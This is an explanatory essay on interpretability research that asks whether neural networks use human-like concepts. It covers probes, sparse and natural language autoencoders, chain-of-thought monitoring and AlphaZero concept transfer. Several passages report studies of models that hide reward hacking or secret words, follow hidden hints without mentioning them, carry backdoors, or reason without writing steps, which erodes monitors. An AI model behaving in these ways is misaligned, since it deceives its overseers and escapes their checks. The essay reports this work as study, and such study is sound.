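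When a user asks how it added two numbers to get 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do them internally without any such guide.

This mismatch shows that Claude's method of addition differs from the one that schools teach and that Claude describes, but it does not show that Claude adds differently from people. The schoolbook method is for pencil and paper, and an adult who answers "95" at once may not know whether their brain carried a 1. People recognise faces and catch balls by procedures they cannot report, and Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how brains work. Nobody has a diagram of a brain adding 36 and 59 to compare with Claude's. Claude's diagram is also incomplete,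 because the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce some features that the model does not have. A person can still learn Claude's method in a minute, and many people already do something like it when they estimate a total and then check the last digit.

In a newer study, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, as if it were doing ordinary addition, and then converts 14 into February. A researcher could easily have guessed the wrong procedure, because the model's representations of the twelve months form a circle, which suggests that it would rotate August halfway round.

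Feucht and colleagues established this by copying part of an activation from one question into another. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted total, such as 14, in more than 60 per cent of trials, although it sometimes added 100 and gave 114, and it never answered with a month. They also copied activations from questions the model had got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63 per cent of those trials the copied activation still produced the correct total, here 30, so the model often went wrong when converting the total back into a month.

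Llama's additions do involve rotation, but on dials with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than on a twelve-month dial. The same 28 units in one layer do this for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The researchers could predictably shift the model's answers to other months by turning the dials, though they had to make the signal ten times its normal strength. Llama's overall strategy is therefore closer to the pupil's than to the small networks', even though the researchers got the idea of what to look for from the small networks.

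Nobody teaches the decimal dials in school, but their form probably comes from human habits. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older and much simpler ways of representing words as numbers, and in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People favour round numbers when they write, so the text has a regular pattern before any model learns from it.

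A model's mistakes don't necessarily reveal its method. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work on long additions in which a model's wrong answers tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal signal for carrying past the boundary between two digits. A pupil who forgets to carry makes an error of the same size for a different reason.

### Familiar concepts with different weights

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind asked people and vision models which of three pictures did not belong. Two people can agree on every fact about the pictures and still choose differently. When the pictures showed a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish, while most of the models chose the cat. The models relied more on features such as the colour and texture of the background. Many kinds of vision model disagreed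 with people in this way, including some that had learned without labels.

The concepts in this example are all familiar to people, who know what a background is and could sort pictures by it if asked. The models probably had the human concepts too. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had already shown that a *linear transformation* of a vision model's activations brings its choices much closer to people's, even for pictures not used to fit the transformation. A linear transformation can stretch, shrink and mix the numbers in an activation, but cannot add information. The models' activations must therefore have already contained much of the information people use, but with too little weight on it.

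The DeepMind researchers used this to retrain models. They had millions of human choices, but these covered only a few thousand pictures, and a large model that trained on them directly would have learned those pictures by heart and lost other skills. So the researchers proceeded in three steps:

1. They left a strong vision model unchanged and trained a small adapter on top of it to reproduce the human choices.
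2. They used this combination as a stand-in for people, and had it make millions of new choices among a million other pictures.
3. They trained other models on those choices.

The retrained models' activations for pictures of two dogs were closer together than before, and those for pictures of an owl and a truck were further apart. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), the paper on this method, tested the models on three kinds of comparison. On one kind, the model that had agreed with people least rose from about 35 per cent agreement, hardly better than guessing among three pictures, to 68.6 per cent. People agreed with one another 61.9 per cent of the time. A model can exceed that figure if it learns to give the most common answer, since individuals often give a different one.

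The retrained models also got better at tasks that didn't involve imitating people, such as learning a new category from a single picture. This suggests that human groupings are useful and not just customary, which supports the view that capable systems have reasons to converge on them. But the original models recognised objects very well without giving those groupings much weight.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement over words. They used experiments from the 1970s in which people had judged how well each of 1,049 items fitted its category, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. They then grouped the same items by the activations each produced in more than 40 language models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' groups matched the human categories at about 0.55 in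 each model's best layer. Model size mattered little. A version of BERT with 340 million weights reached 0.60 and did at least as well as models a hundred times larger.

The models matched human judgments much less closely within the categories. People think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's representations reflected this, "robin" would lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. For most of the models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2, although BERT reached 0.38.

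Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade between compression and nuance. Filing thousands of species under "bird" saves effort but loses what distinguishes them. They measure this trade with a formula in which a lower total is more efficient:

L = complexity + distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. If eight items form two groups of four, it is 1 bit, and if they form four groups of two, it is 2 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. Larger groups reduce complexity but usually increase distortion, because their members have less in common. In every comparison, the language models' groups had a lower total of complexity and distortion than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, whereas people keep details that look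 wasteful by this measure but help them reason flexibly.

The formula favours the models, however, because it uses distances computed from a model's own activations, and the method that sorted the items searches for groups that make these distances small. People formed their categories without regard to any model's activations, so their categories could hardly have scored better. The weak agreement about typical members does not depend on the formula and is better evidence of a real difference. But closeness between two words is a rough measure of what a model has learned about them, and another test might show closer agreement, as one did for the word associations that Chlapanis and colleagues studied.

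The evidence from both pictures and words supports the claim that neural networks weight features differently from people. The networks share broad categories with people but arrange things differently within or across them, and people can describe the differences with ordinary words like "texture", "background" and "typical".

### Do chess concepts disappear in deeper layers?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess network with 270 million weights and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations. They took positions that experts had labelled with one of six concepts, such as control of the centre or a knight outpost (an advanced square where a knight is hard to drive away). They then trained probes to recognise each concept from the network's activations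 at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15.

The probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but by layer 15 their accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Because the deeper layers are closer to the choice of a move, Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network moves away from human concepts as it approaches a good decision. They call its later representations alien.

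A fall in probe accuracy could also mean that the network used a concept and then discarded it. Its last layers have to produce a move, and a move contains much less information than the reasons for it. Similarly, a player who has decided to put a knight on an outpost can announce the move without still thinking about the reasons for it. If the chess network works like this, suppressing "knight outpost" in an early layer should change the move, even though no probe can find the concept in later layers.

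The network may also have kept the information in another form. A simple probe looks for a single direction in the activations that separates positions with the concept from those without it. A later layer might combine control of the centre with the state of both kings and the number of moves before an attack arrives, so that the concept would still affect the activations, but not along any one direction. This kind of recoding has been shown to happen in clock multiplication, where the information looked disordered until researchers used a different tool.

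Fu and colleagues show that a simple probe can do badly even when a pattern is clearly present. They trained two networks of different designs on the same text. Both represented numbers with a wave of period 10, which corresponds to the last digit, and the wave was stronger in the network with the older design. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a probe scored 85 at reading the last digit from the newer network. But it did no better than chance on the older one, because other differences between the numbers obscured the wave.

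Lomasov and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network that read the activations for the whole board description at once. It too became less accurate in the deeper layers, which counts somewhat against the idea that the information was only recoded. But this probe did worse than the simple ones almost everywhere, and reached only 57 to 67 per cent accuracy on ordinary positions. Because it detected concepts poorly even where they are known to be present, its lower accuracy in the deeper layers is weak evidence that they are missing there.

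As a further test, Lomasov and colleagues collected 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-row pieces start in a random order. Memorised openings are useless in this game, but the strategic concepts still apply. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions. The researchers report a drop of 10 to 20 per cent, but in their results table accuracy falls by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the probe. They infer that the network has memorised configurations rather than grasped principles.

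The network's own play gives some support to the claim that it relies on memorised configurations, since it drops towards amateur level in Chess960. The probes are weaker evidence, because a probe trained on ordinary positions may have learned features that accompany a concept only in those positions. The best kind of probe still recognised the concepts in 71 to 77 per cent of the new positions. If the network did rely on memorised configurations, that would show that its grasp of human concepts is limited, not that it has concepts humans lack.

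To find such a concept, researchers would have to identify a pattern in the deeper layers, show by intervention that the network uses it to choose moves, and then try seriously to describe it and fail. Lomasov and colleagues looked for six concepts that chess players already had, and did not intervene on the network. Their results would be the same whether the deeper layers contained concepts no player has or familiar concepts in a form the probes could not read.

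## Putting a network's internal states into words

If capable networks converge on human concepts, people can explain a network by finding those concepts in its activations and working out when each one matters. Most interpretability research takes this approach. Its results depend on when researchers introduce human words, because a method that starts from a list of human concepts can only find concepts on that list.

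### Where the labels come from

To use a probe, a researcher chooses a property and labels examples by it before training a classifier on the model's activations. Even a successful probe may pick up information the model does not use. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) also notes that different probing methods can disagree. As a check, researchers can train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it does almost as well on those, its success reflects the probe's ability to learn labels more than the information in the activations.

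A *concept vector* is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a chosen concept. To find the vector for "striped", a researcher usually trains a probe on pictures with and without stripes (Schut, 2025, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*). The vector is the direction that leads most directly from one group to the other. A person chooses both the concept and the examples, and a poor choice of examples can distort the vector. Schut made sets of artificial pictures in which redness and triangles appeared together increasingly often. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and red then scored higher as an influence on how the network recognised striped triangles.

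A *sparse autoencoder* does not start from a chosen concept. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ s₁ × direction₁ + s₂ × direction₂ + …

Nearly all the strengths s₁, s₂ and so on are zero for any one activation. Training rewards the autoencoder for an accurate sum and penalises it for using too many directions at once. After training, a person or another model reads the texts where a direction is strongest and labels the direction with what they have in common, such as "French" or "legal language".

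In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that nothing in this training makes the directions readable. Researchers usually test a label by whether it predicts where the direction will be active, and a label can pass this test even if it describes something that only accompanies the real pattern. If all the French texts in a sample were contracts, "French" and "legal language" would predict the direction's activity equally well.

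Intervening on the network is a better test of a label. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A direction labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that direction and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have exposed a wrong label. But such experiments take a lot of human effort for every prompt, and the directions came from a substitute network that the researchers had trained to imitate the original.

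### The sampling problem

Suppose a linguist studies an unfamiliar language only by asking its speakers to translate a list of English words. Most of the words have a translation, so the linguist reports that the language divides up the world much as English does, although any words in the language with no English equivalent never came up.

Probes and concept vectors find only the concepts that researchers choose to look for. Sparse autoencoders could do better, since their directions come from the activations, but a direction that nobody can name is hard to study and easy to leave out of a paper. Gurnee and colleagues found Claude's workspace with the Jacobian lens, and its output consists of tokens from the model's vocabulary. The familiar concepts that researchers have found are really there, but their share of published findings is not an estimate of their share in the network. To estimate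 that, researchers would have to pick directions at random from those that affect behaviour, try hard to label each one, and count the failures.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that produces whole descriptions of activations instead of matching them to a list. The method uses two modified copies of the model being studied (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

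The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text. Its fixed prompt asks for a description, and the program inserts the activation where the numbers for one word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the original activation came from, and its only input is the text.

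Training aims to make the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original:

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's text, R(V(h)) is the reconstruction, and the double bars denote the distance between the two lists of numbers. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to a good reconstruction.

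The score compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation:

score = 1 − (loss ÷ loss from guessing the average)

Suppose each activation were a single number, and four of them were 2, 4, 6 and 12. Always guessing the average, 6, gives squared errors of 16, 4, 0 and 36, which average 14. Reconstructions of 3, 4, 8 and 9 give squared errors of 1, 0, 4 and 9, which average 3.5. The score is 1 − 3.5 ÷ 14 = 0.75, so the text preserved three quarters of the variation.

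This objective does not require readable English, and in some early experiments the text became nonsense while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty later kept the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries. Training on the summaries alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

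Human expectations therefore also shape the whole way of describing what a model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, but they did check whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

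### What the descriptions revealed

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had started the second, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

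The edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no numbers. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

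An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model wrote any of it, as if the model had taken the user for a foreigner. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that a model represents its situation as a test when it doesn't say so. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports such signs in 16 per cent of responses to a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26 per cent for a standard set of programming problems and under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations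 with users who had shared their data.

Researchers can't directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so they changed things that should affect that belief. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, their measure of the belief fell or stayed the same in every case. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that responded to artificial-sounding prompts or the layout of exam questions would change in the same way.

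Researchers can test descriptions of a network's internal states on models trained to keep a secret, because they already know what the secret is. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, an automated investigator that could read descriptions of the model's activations identified this motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They described how each model's activations differed from those of the original model, and recovered the word in most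 cases.

### False statements

The descriptions contain many errors. One wrongly listed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text about the rabbit. Another, of a passage about Korean history, named a historical source that was not in the passage. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring words. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

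In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of system on three open models, but found that the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and more bad writing as the reconstructions improved. They also tested the four systems that Anthropic had released for open models. Another language model judged that the preceding text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of these systems' claims.

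These figures probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. The judge compared each claim with the preceding text, which may not support a description that correctly reports what the model predicts will come next. The descriptions were also informative. A judge given only the description of an activation could answer 79 to 86 per cent of questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, and could pick the real continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

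A description can be both useful and false, as in one of Lek and colleagues' examples. The text gave Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the person's real name. The description indicated that someone's real name was being given, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the last two share several letters with "Grizzell", which may have helped the reconstructor.

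### What a good score proves

A high score means that the text contains enough information to rebuild much of the activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that this doesn't make the text a true description of the activation. Suppose a description says that a state occurs at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to identify the state, the reconstructor can succeed without the claim about softening bad news. Replacing that claim with a false one would change the score only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction. Researchers could tell the claims apart by intervening on the model, because the claims imply different effects on what it writes.

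Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth helps reconstruction. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting one on an unrelated subject. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this if the reconstructor rewards closeness, since true claims tend to be closest. The deleted claims were all about the text, so the experiment did not test any claim about how the model works. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a case in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

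True information can also earn no reward. Lek and colleagues imagine activations that are arrows of length 1, equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But if the reconstructor guesses east, its squared error is 0 or 4, which averages 2, no better than it could do without the description. Lek and colleagues changed the task so that the reconstructor also received a blurred copy of the activation. If the blurred arrow might point north or east, the same description shows that it points east, and so earns a reward. With this change, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78 to 61 per cent for one model and by smaller amounts for the other two, while the descriptions remained about as useful.

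A false claim can also come from what the verbalizer already knows. If an activation recorded only that a text was about the Eiffel Tower, a verbalizer might add Paris from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined earlier methods of this kind and found that descriptions often reflected the knowledge of the model that wrote them more than that of the model under study.

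For ordinary behaviour, researchers can check a description by intervention, as they did with the rabbit. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the method's main purpose is to find hidden motives and unspoken beliefs, for which there is usually no independent record. The tests with planted secrets show that descriptions can reveal something a model conceals, but an investigator who didn't know the secret would still have to separate true claims from false ones.

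### Asking the model

Asking a model what is going on inside it would be simpler, but a fluent answer may have little to do with the actual process. When asked how it adds, Claude describes the method taught in schools, not the one researchers traced. To test such answers fairly, researchers must already know the model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, in which researchers added a pattern for a chosen concept to a model's activations, and the model could sometimes identify the concept.

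Other researchers have trained models to describe their own activations and found that a model explains its own internal states better than another model can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this is because a model already works with activations in its own format, while another model must first learn to translate them. Similarly, a Portuguese speaker reads a Portuguese diary more easily than a Finnish speaker does, even if someone else wrote it. The advantage is therefore weak evidence that models introspect as people do. Their reports can still be useful, since a correct report is informative however the model produced it.

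People make similar mistakes about themselves. In experiments that Šekrst and Geld describe, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants did not notice and explained a choice they had not made. The researchers could detect the error only because they had recorded the original choice. In later work, misleading feedback influenced people more when their own evidence for the decision was weak, which suggests that such reports are not entirely made up.

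The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished between reporting one's thoughts during a task and explaining why one reached a conclusion, which takes further inference. If something similar holds for models, a report that Texas was involved in an answer deserves more trust than an account of how Texas led to that answer. A model may also be unable to report some of its states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular cue. Such a model may be unable to name the cue even when other methods can detect it.

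### Written and unwritten reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, is the most widely used account of how they reach conclusions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called it a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). OpenAI later found that monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only a model's actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

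A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which researchers cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the answer often stayed the same. In others, researchers added a misleading hint to the question, and the model followed the hint without mentioning it. Training had rewarded the models for right answers, not for accurate accounts of how they reached them.

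The text is more trustworthy when the model needs it to work out the answer. Someone who multiplies two six-digit numbers on paper has to write down the partial results, so the paper records real steps. If that person learns to do the whole calculation mentally, anything they write is optional. Language models are moving in the same direction. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

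According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes.

In research at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predicted text better after their initial training could also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). Some design changes also let models solve more without writing, and later stages of training could give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but expect written reasoning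 to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong collects further evidence that models that predict text better do more unwritten reasoning.

A model that can reason without writing may still write an honest account of its reasoning, and its unwritten steps may still be familiar ones, like those in a person's mental arithmetic. But the more a model reasons without writing, the more an explanation has to come from its activations.

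### When the route has no words

If a model reaches an answer much as a person would, a description in words can explain a great deal. In the Dallas example, each step has an ordinary name, the steps follow one another as a person's thoughts might, and researchers can test them by replacing Texas with California inside the model. A verbalizer could suggest the steps with little effort, and interventions could confirm them.

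If a network reaches its answer in a way unlike a human's, a correct description of its activations might still miss how it does so. For example, a verbalizer that could read the activations of the small network that adds on a clock by rotation might write that the network is adding 7 and 8 and that the answer is 3. This would be true, and might be enough for the reconstructor, but it would leave out the angles the network uses to add. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their method describes what an activation contains at one point, and cannot show how representations are arranged, how they combine across layers, or what algorithm the model follows.

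The same applies to a concept that humans lack. Pierucci and colleagues imagined a pattern that responds to some surprises and not others. A description might identify it by listing cases such as a deceptive promise, and the reconstructor could rebuild the pattern from the list. The score would be high even if no reader could say what the cases had in common or predict the next one. A good reconstruction is therefore little evidence that humans have the concept.

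The missing part of a reconstruction is not evidence that they lack one, either. Reconstructions with scores of 0.6 to 0.8 lose between a fifth and two fifths of the variation. Some of that may be noise, and some may be detail that did not fit, since each description is shorter than about 500 tokens. The rest may be information the verbalizer cannot put into words. The size of the missing part is a poor guide to its importance, since even Claude's workspace accounts for only a small part of the variation.

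Researchers could begin to separate these possibilities by allowing longer descriptions and seeing how much of the loss disappears. They could also replace the original activation with the reconstructed one while the model runs. If the model then lost an ability, the missing part must have contained something that ability depended on, and researchers could search that part for patterns that no description had captured.

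## Studying and learning concepts that humans lack

If researchers found a pattern that a network clearly relied on but nobody could put into words, they could study it without naming it or try to teach people the concept behind it. Nobody has confirmed such a pattern, so the plan for studying one is still only a proposal. Teaching has gone further, since researchers have extracted unfamiliar ideas from a chess program and tested whether some of the world's best players could learn them.

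### Studying a pattern before naming it

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish *identifying* a representation from *interpreting* it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can find it reliably and change it with repeatable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say what distinction it encodes. Pierucci and colleagues propose leaving interpretation until last, whereas most researchers start with it.

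Scientists already work this way with animals. Pierucci and colleagues cite a program that learned to pick out the notes, syllables and phrases of canary song from recordings, without anyone telling it what they were for. For a language model, their proposal comes to five steps:

1. Find a pattern that recurs across many inputs, starting from the activations and not from a human concept.
2. Strengthen or suppress the pattern and measure what changes.
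3. Make matched changes elsewhere in the network and compare the effects.
4. Map how the pattern relates to other patterns.
5. Ask what it means.

The comparison in the third step is necessary because almost any large disturbance changes what a model writes. If, for example, strengthening a pattern changes 30 answers out of 100, the pattern probably has a special effect if random changes of the same size alter only 3 answers, but probably not if they alter 28. Researchers who suppress a pattern also have to justify their choice of baseline, because setting the pattern to zero may put the network in an unusual state instead of removing the pattern.

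Anyone who searches thousands of patterns for striking effects will also find some by luck. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want researchers to test each candidate again on new data, with a procedure fixed in advance. They suggest measuring the evidence with a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = P(results | the pattern has its own effect) ÷ P(results | only context and general disruption matter)

A factor of 20 means that the results are 20 times as probable if the pattern has an effect of its own.

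### Working through an imaginary case

Pierucci and colleagues imagined a pattern, here called pattern 512, that responds to some surprises in promises, music, law and computer programs but not to others. It can illustrate what studying and learning a concept that humans lack would involve.

Researchers would first check that pattern 512 responds to new promises, programs and pieces of music, and record which similar cases it does not respond to. They might then suppress it while the model reads a program whose last line reverses the result. If the model now predicted the result as though the last line were missing, and suppressing random patterns had no such effect, pattern 512 would have a role in how the model handles late changes. They would repeat the test with promises and music, since the pattern might affect the model's predictions in one field and only accompany something else in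 another.

To map pattern 512, researchers would measure which patterns lie closest to it. It might be nearer to the pattern for exceptions than to the one for surprise. They could also look for an operation that combines pattern 512 with a second pattern to produce a third, and check that it works on cases they had not used to find it. They would collect possible descriptions, such as "an expectation that later turns out wrong", only after these steps, and then test how well each predicts the pattern's response to new cases.

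If every description failed, the researchers could still detect the pattern whenever it was active, predict its effect on the model's answers in the situations they had tested, and suppress it if the effect was harmful. But they could not tell by reading a new contract or program whether it would activate the pattern; they would have to run the model to find out. They also could not judge whether the model was right to treat these cases alike, or predict what the pattern would do in a situation unlike any they had tried.

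The patterns that Pierucci and colleagues describe in this way are all hypothetical, and a real one would be hard to confirm. They require that attempts to interpret the pattern give weak or unstable results while the pattern itself stays stable. This could happen because humans lack the concept, but it could also happen because the researchers labelled the pattern badly after looking at too few examples. Pattern 512 might also be two familiar patterns that their method failed to separate. Clock multiplication looked foreign until somebody analysed it with a better tool. The strength of the evidence that a pattern is beyond human concepts therefore depends on how thoroughly people have tried to describe it.

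### Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero was a promising place to look for concepts that people lacked, because it played chess better than any human and had learned without human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched the system for concepts that players already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead started their search from the plans that AlphaZero preferred.

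AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation it liked best and some that it rated lower. They then searched for a direction in the activations along which the preferred continuation scored at least as high at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here v is the direction, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at the same step of the better and the worse continuation. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the better continuation gave (2, 5) and then (3, 1), while the worse one gave (1, 6) and then (1, 2). The direction (1, 0) uses only the first number. It passes because the better continuation scores higher at both steps, 2 against 1 and then 3 against 1. The direction (0, 1) fails at the first step, where the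 better continuation scores 5 and the worse one scores 6. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 numbers, and their method favours directions that use few of them.

Schut and colleagues also used each direction to find other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred plan passes the same test. They call these positions *prototypes* and used them as teaching material. Many of the directions represented known concepts or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

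The first filter was whether another AI system could learn the concept. The researchers used an early version of AlphaZero as the student, one that agreed with the finished version on fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. The student improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it was learning something more specific than how to play chess well. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

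The second filter tested whether the concept was new to people. Schut and colleagues fed human grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and checked which set of activations better reconstructed the concept's direction. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games were consistently better, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

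The novelty filter avoids arguments about whether an idea is "really" new, but it measures how people have played rather than what they know. Grandmasters might know of an idea but seldom think it worth trying.

### What the grandmasters learned

In the experiment, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concept in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

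| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle that illustrates this idea, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moved it further, to attack a knight and tempt Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, which chess manuals value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six. Because Black's pawn had advanced, Black's king was exposed and White stood better. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. Players know how to provoke a weakness and how to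 sacrifice a queen, but they rarely combine the two for such a distant reward.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with eight gains, three ties and two losses it must be at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than they report. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. After seeing a series of surprising solutions, the players may have just learned to distrust the natural move, though Schut and colleagues doubt that this would affect such experienced players much. They compared the student network's results with training on random positions, but made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The grandmasters probably learned something from AlphaZero, but the experiment does not show how much of it was specific to the concepts.

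It is also debatable whether the players gained new concepts. Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, and they suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly because it gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. These differences sound like familiar concepts weighted differently. But the grandmasters called some moves "something new" and "not natural", and the researchers could not say exactly what the positions for one concept had in common. They instead compared it with named concepts and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. The player who studied that concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, so people can evidently begin to use a concept before anybody can define it.

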